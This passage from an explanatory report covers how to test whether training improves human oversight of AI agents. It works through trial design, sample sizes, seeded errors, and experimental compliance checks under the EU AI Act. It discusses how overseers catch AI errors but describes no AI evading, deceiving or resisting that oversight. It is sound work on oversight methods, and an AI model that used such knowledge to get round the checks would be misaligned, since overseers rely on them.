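4. Plant new errors in June and compare the trained teams with those still waiting.
5. Count every team in the half it was assigned to, even if some of its members skipped the course.
6. Train the remaining teams in September and test everyone again in December.

Every team gets the course eventually, which makes the delay easier for managers to accept. The June comparison also accounts for changes that affected everyone, such as a new model. The fifth step avoids the problem with the interactive phishing lessons, where people who chose to finish may have differed from those who didn't.

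The group then has to decide how many observations it needs. One observation is one seeded error that a team either catches or misses. Suppose untrained teams catch 44%, close to the 41% that managers caught when Wiles and colleagues told them an AI tool had done the work, and the group hopes the course will raise this to 54%. The usual formula for each half of the trial is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

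The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. Substituting the numbers gives 7.84 × 0.4948 ÷ 0.01, or about 388 observations in each half.

That assumes the observations are independent, but members of a team share a manager, a spreadsheet and habits. If the correlation within teams is 0.05 and each team contributes ten observations, the 388 observations needed in each half increase by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 563. Each half then needs 57 teams.

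Planting more errors per team would reduce how many teams the group needs, but not below about 20 in each half. With 50 errors per team, it would still need 27. Using each team's results from before the course could reduce the number of teams needed somewhat.

A ten-point improvement may also be optimistic. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. If the course helped by only 1.7 points, as the phishing lessons did, the group would need about 13,400 independent observations in each half. A trial with 388 would probably find nothing significant, but that would not show the course was useless.

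### Why few firms could show fewer incidents

A drop in serious incidents would be more convincing than a rise in seeded errors caught, but incidents are rare. Suppose 2% of agents have one in any given month, and training cuts that to 1%. By the same formula, the sample needed is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 agent-months in each half. The expected counts would then be around 46 incidents without training and 23 with it. With only 100 agent-months in each half, they would be two and one, and one or two chance incidents could erase or reverse the difference.

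A firm with ten agents in each half would need 230 months, or about 19 years. It would need longer if accident rates varied between agents, and the agents would have changed greatly by then. By seeding errors, a firm can create in a week the events it would otherwise wait years to count.

Incident reports can also mislead because a trained team may notice and report payments that an untrained team never discovers, so a good course could raise the number of recorded incidents. The group should have the same auditor check a random sample from each half instead of relying on the teams' reports.

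*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that field experiments are expensive and that the firms willing to run them tend to be large, so the smaller workplaces where most people work go unstudied. Smaller firms could pool their results through a trade association or the agent's vendor.

The clerk can still learn something on her own from 20 seeded errors. If all five errors with altered bank details get through, she knows what to practise next. But the test can't show whether the course worked, because if her office catches nine of the 20, its true catch rate could be between roughly 23% and 67%.

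### Testing oversight by experiment

Regulators have a similar problem in checking whether a firm's human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training. Or researchers could test overseers by having them monitor an AI system for a set period and recording whether they detect its errors, step in when necessary and correct its decisions properly.

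The experiment tests whether oversight achieves the law's purpose. The physicians in Lahore would have passed the training item after their 20-hour course, but faulty AI advice still lowered their scores. Researchers could also compare two screen designs or two ways of dividing the work to learn how to improve oversight as well as whether it passes.

Experimental testing is expensive. Langer and colleagues note that it requires specialists in studying human behaviour, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. They favour combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards a firm could justify almost any arrangement after the fact, and small businesses would struggle to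 know whether they comply.

Nuclear power already combines records with tests. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test each year. An operator who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest a similar rule, which nobody has tried yet, for people who check automated work, with the amount of practice set by how many errors they need to catch.

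### The search for a 2026 study

A narrow search of one archive of research preprints found no 2026 study that measured training in agent oversight against deployment outcomes, though a journal or company may have published one. A gap would not be surprising. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with indirect measures.

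Two studies come fairly close. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) reports an eight-week study of an agent working with a software team that handled faults in an online service. Eight operators took part. All the engineers were briefly trained to read the agent's output and review its changes to their documentation, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the agent. They were also software engineers, unlike the clerk.

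*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a much larger experiment at Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 real chats over 17 days in August 2024. Workers in the treatment group supervised an agent that handled some of their chats. Alibaba randomised access to the agent rather than training, so the experiment can't show whether training helps. But a company that size could give an extra lesson to a randomly chosen half of the workers who supervise the agent, then compare how many of the agent's mistakes reached customers in each half.
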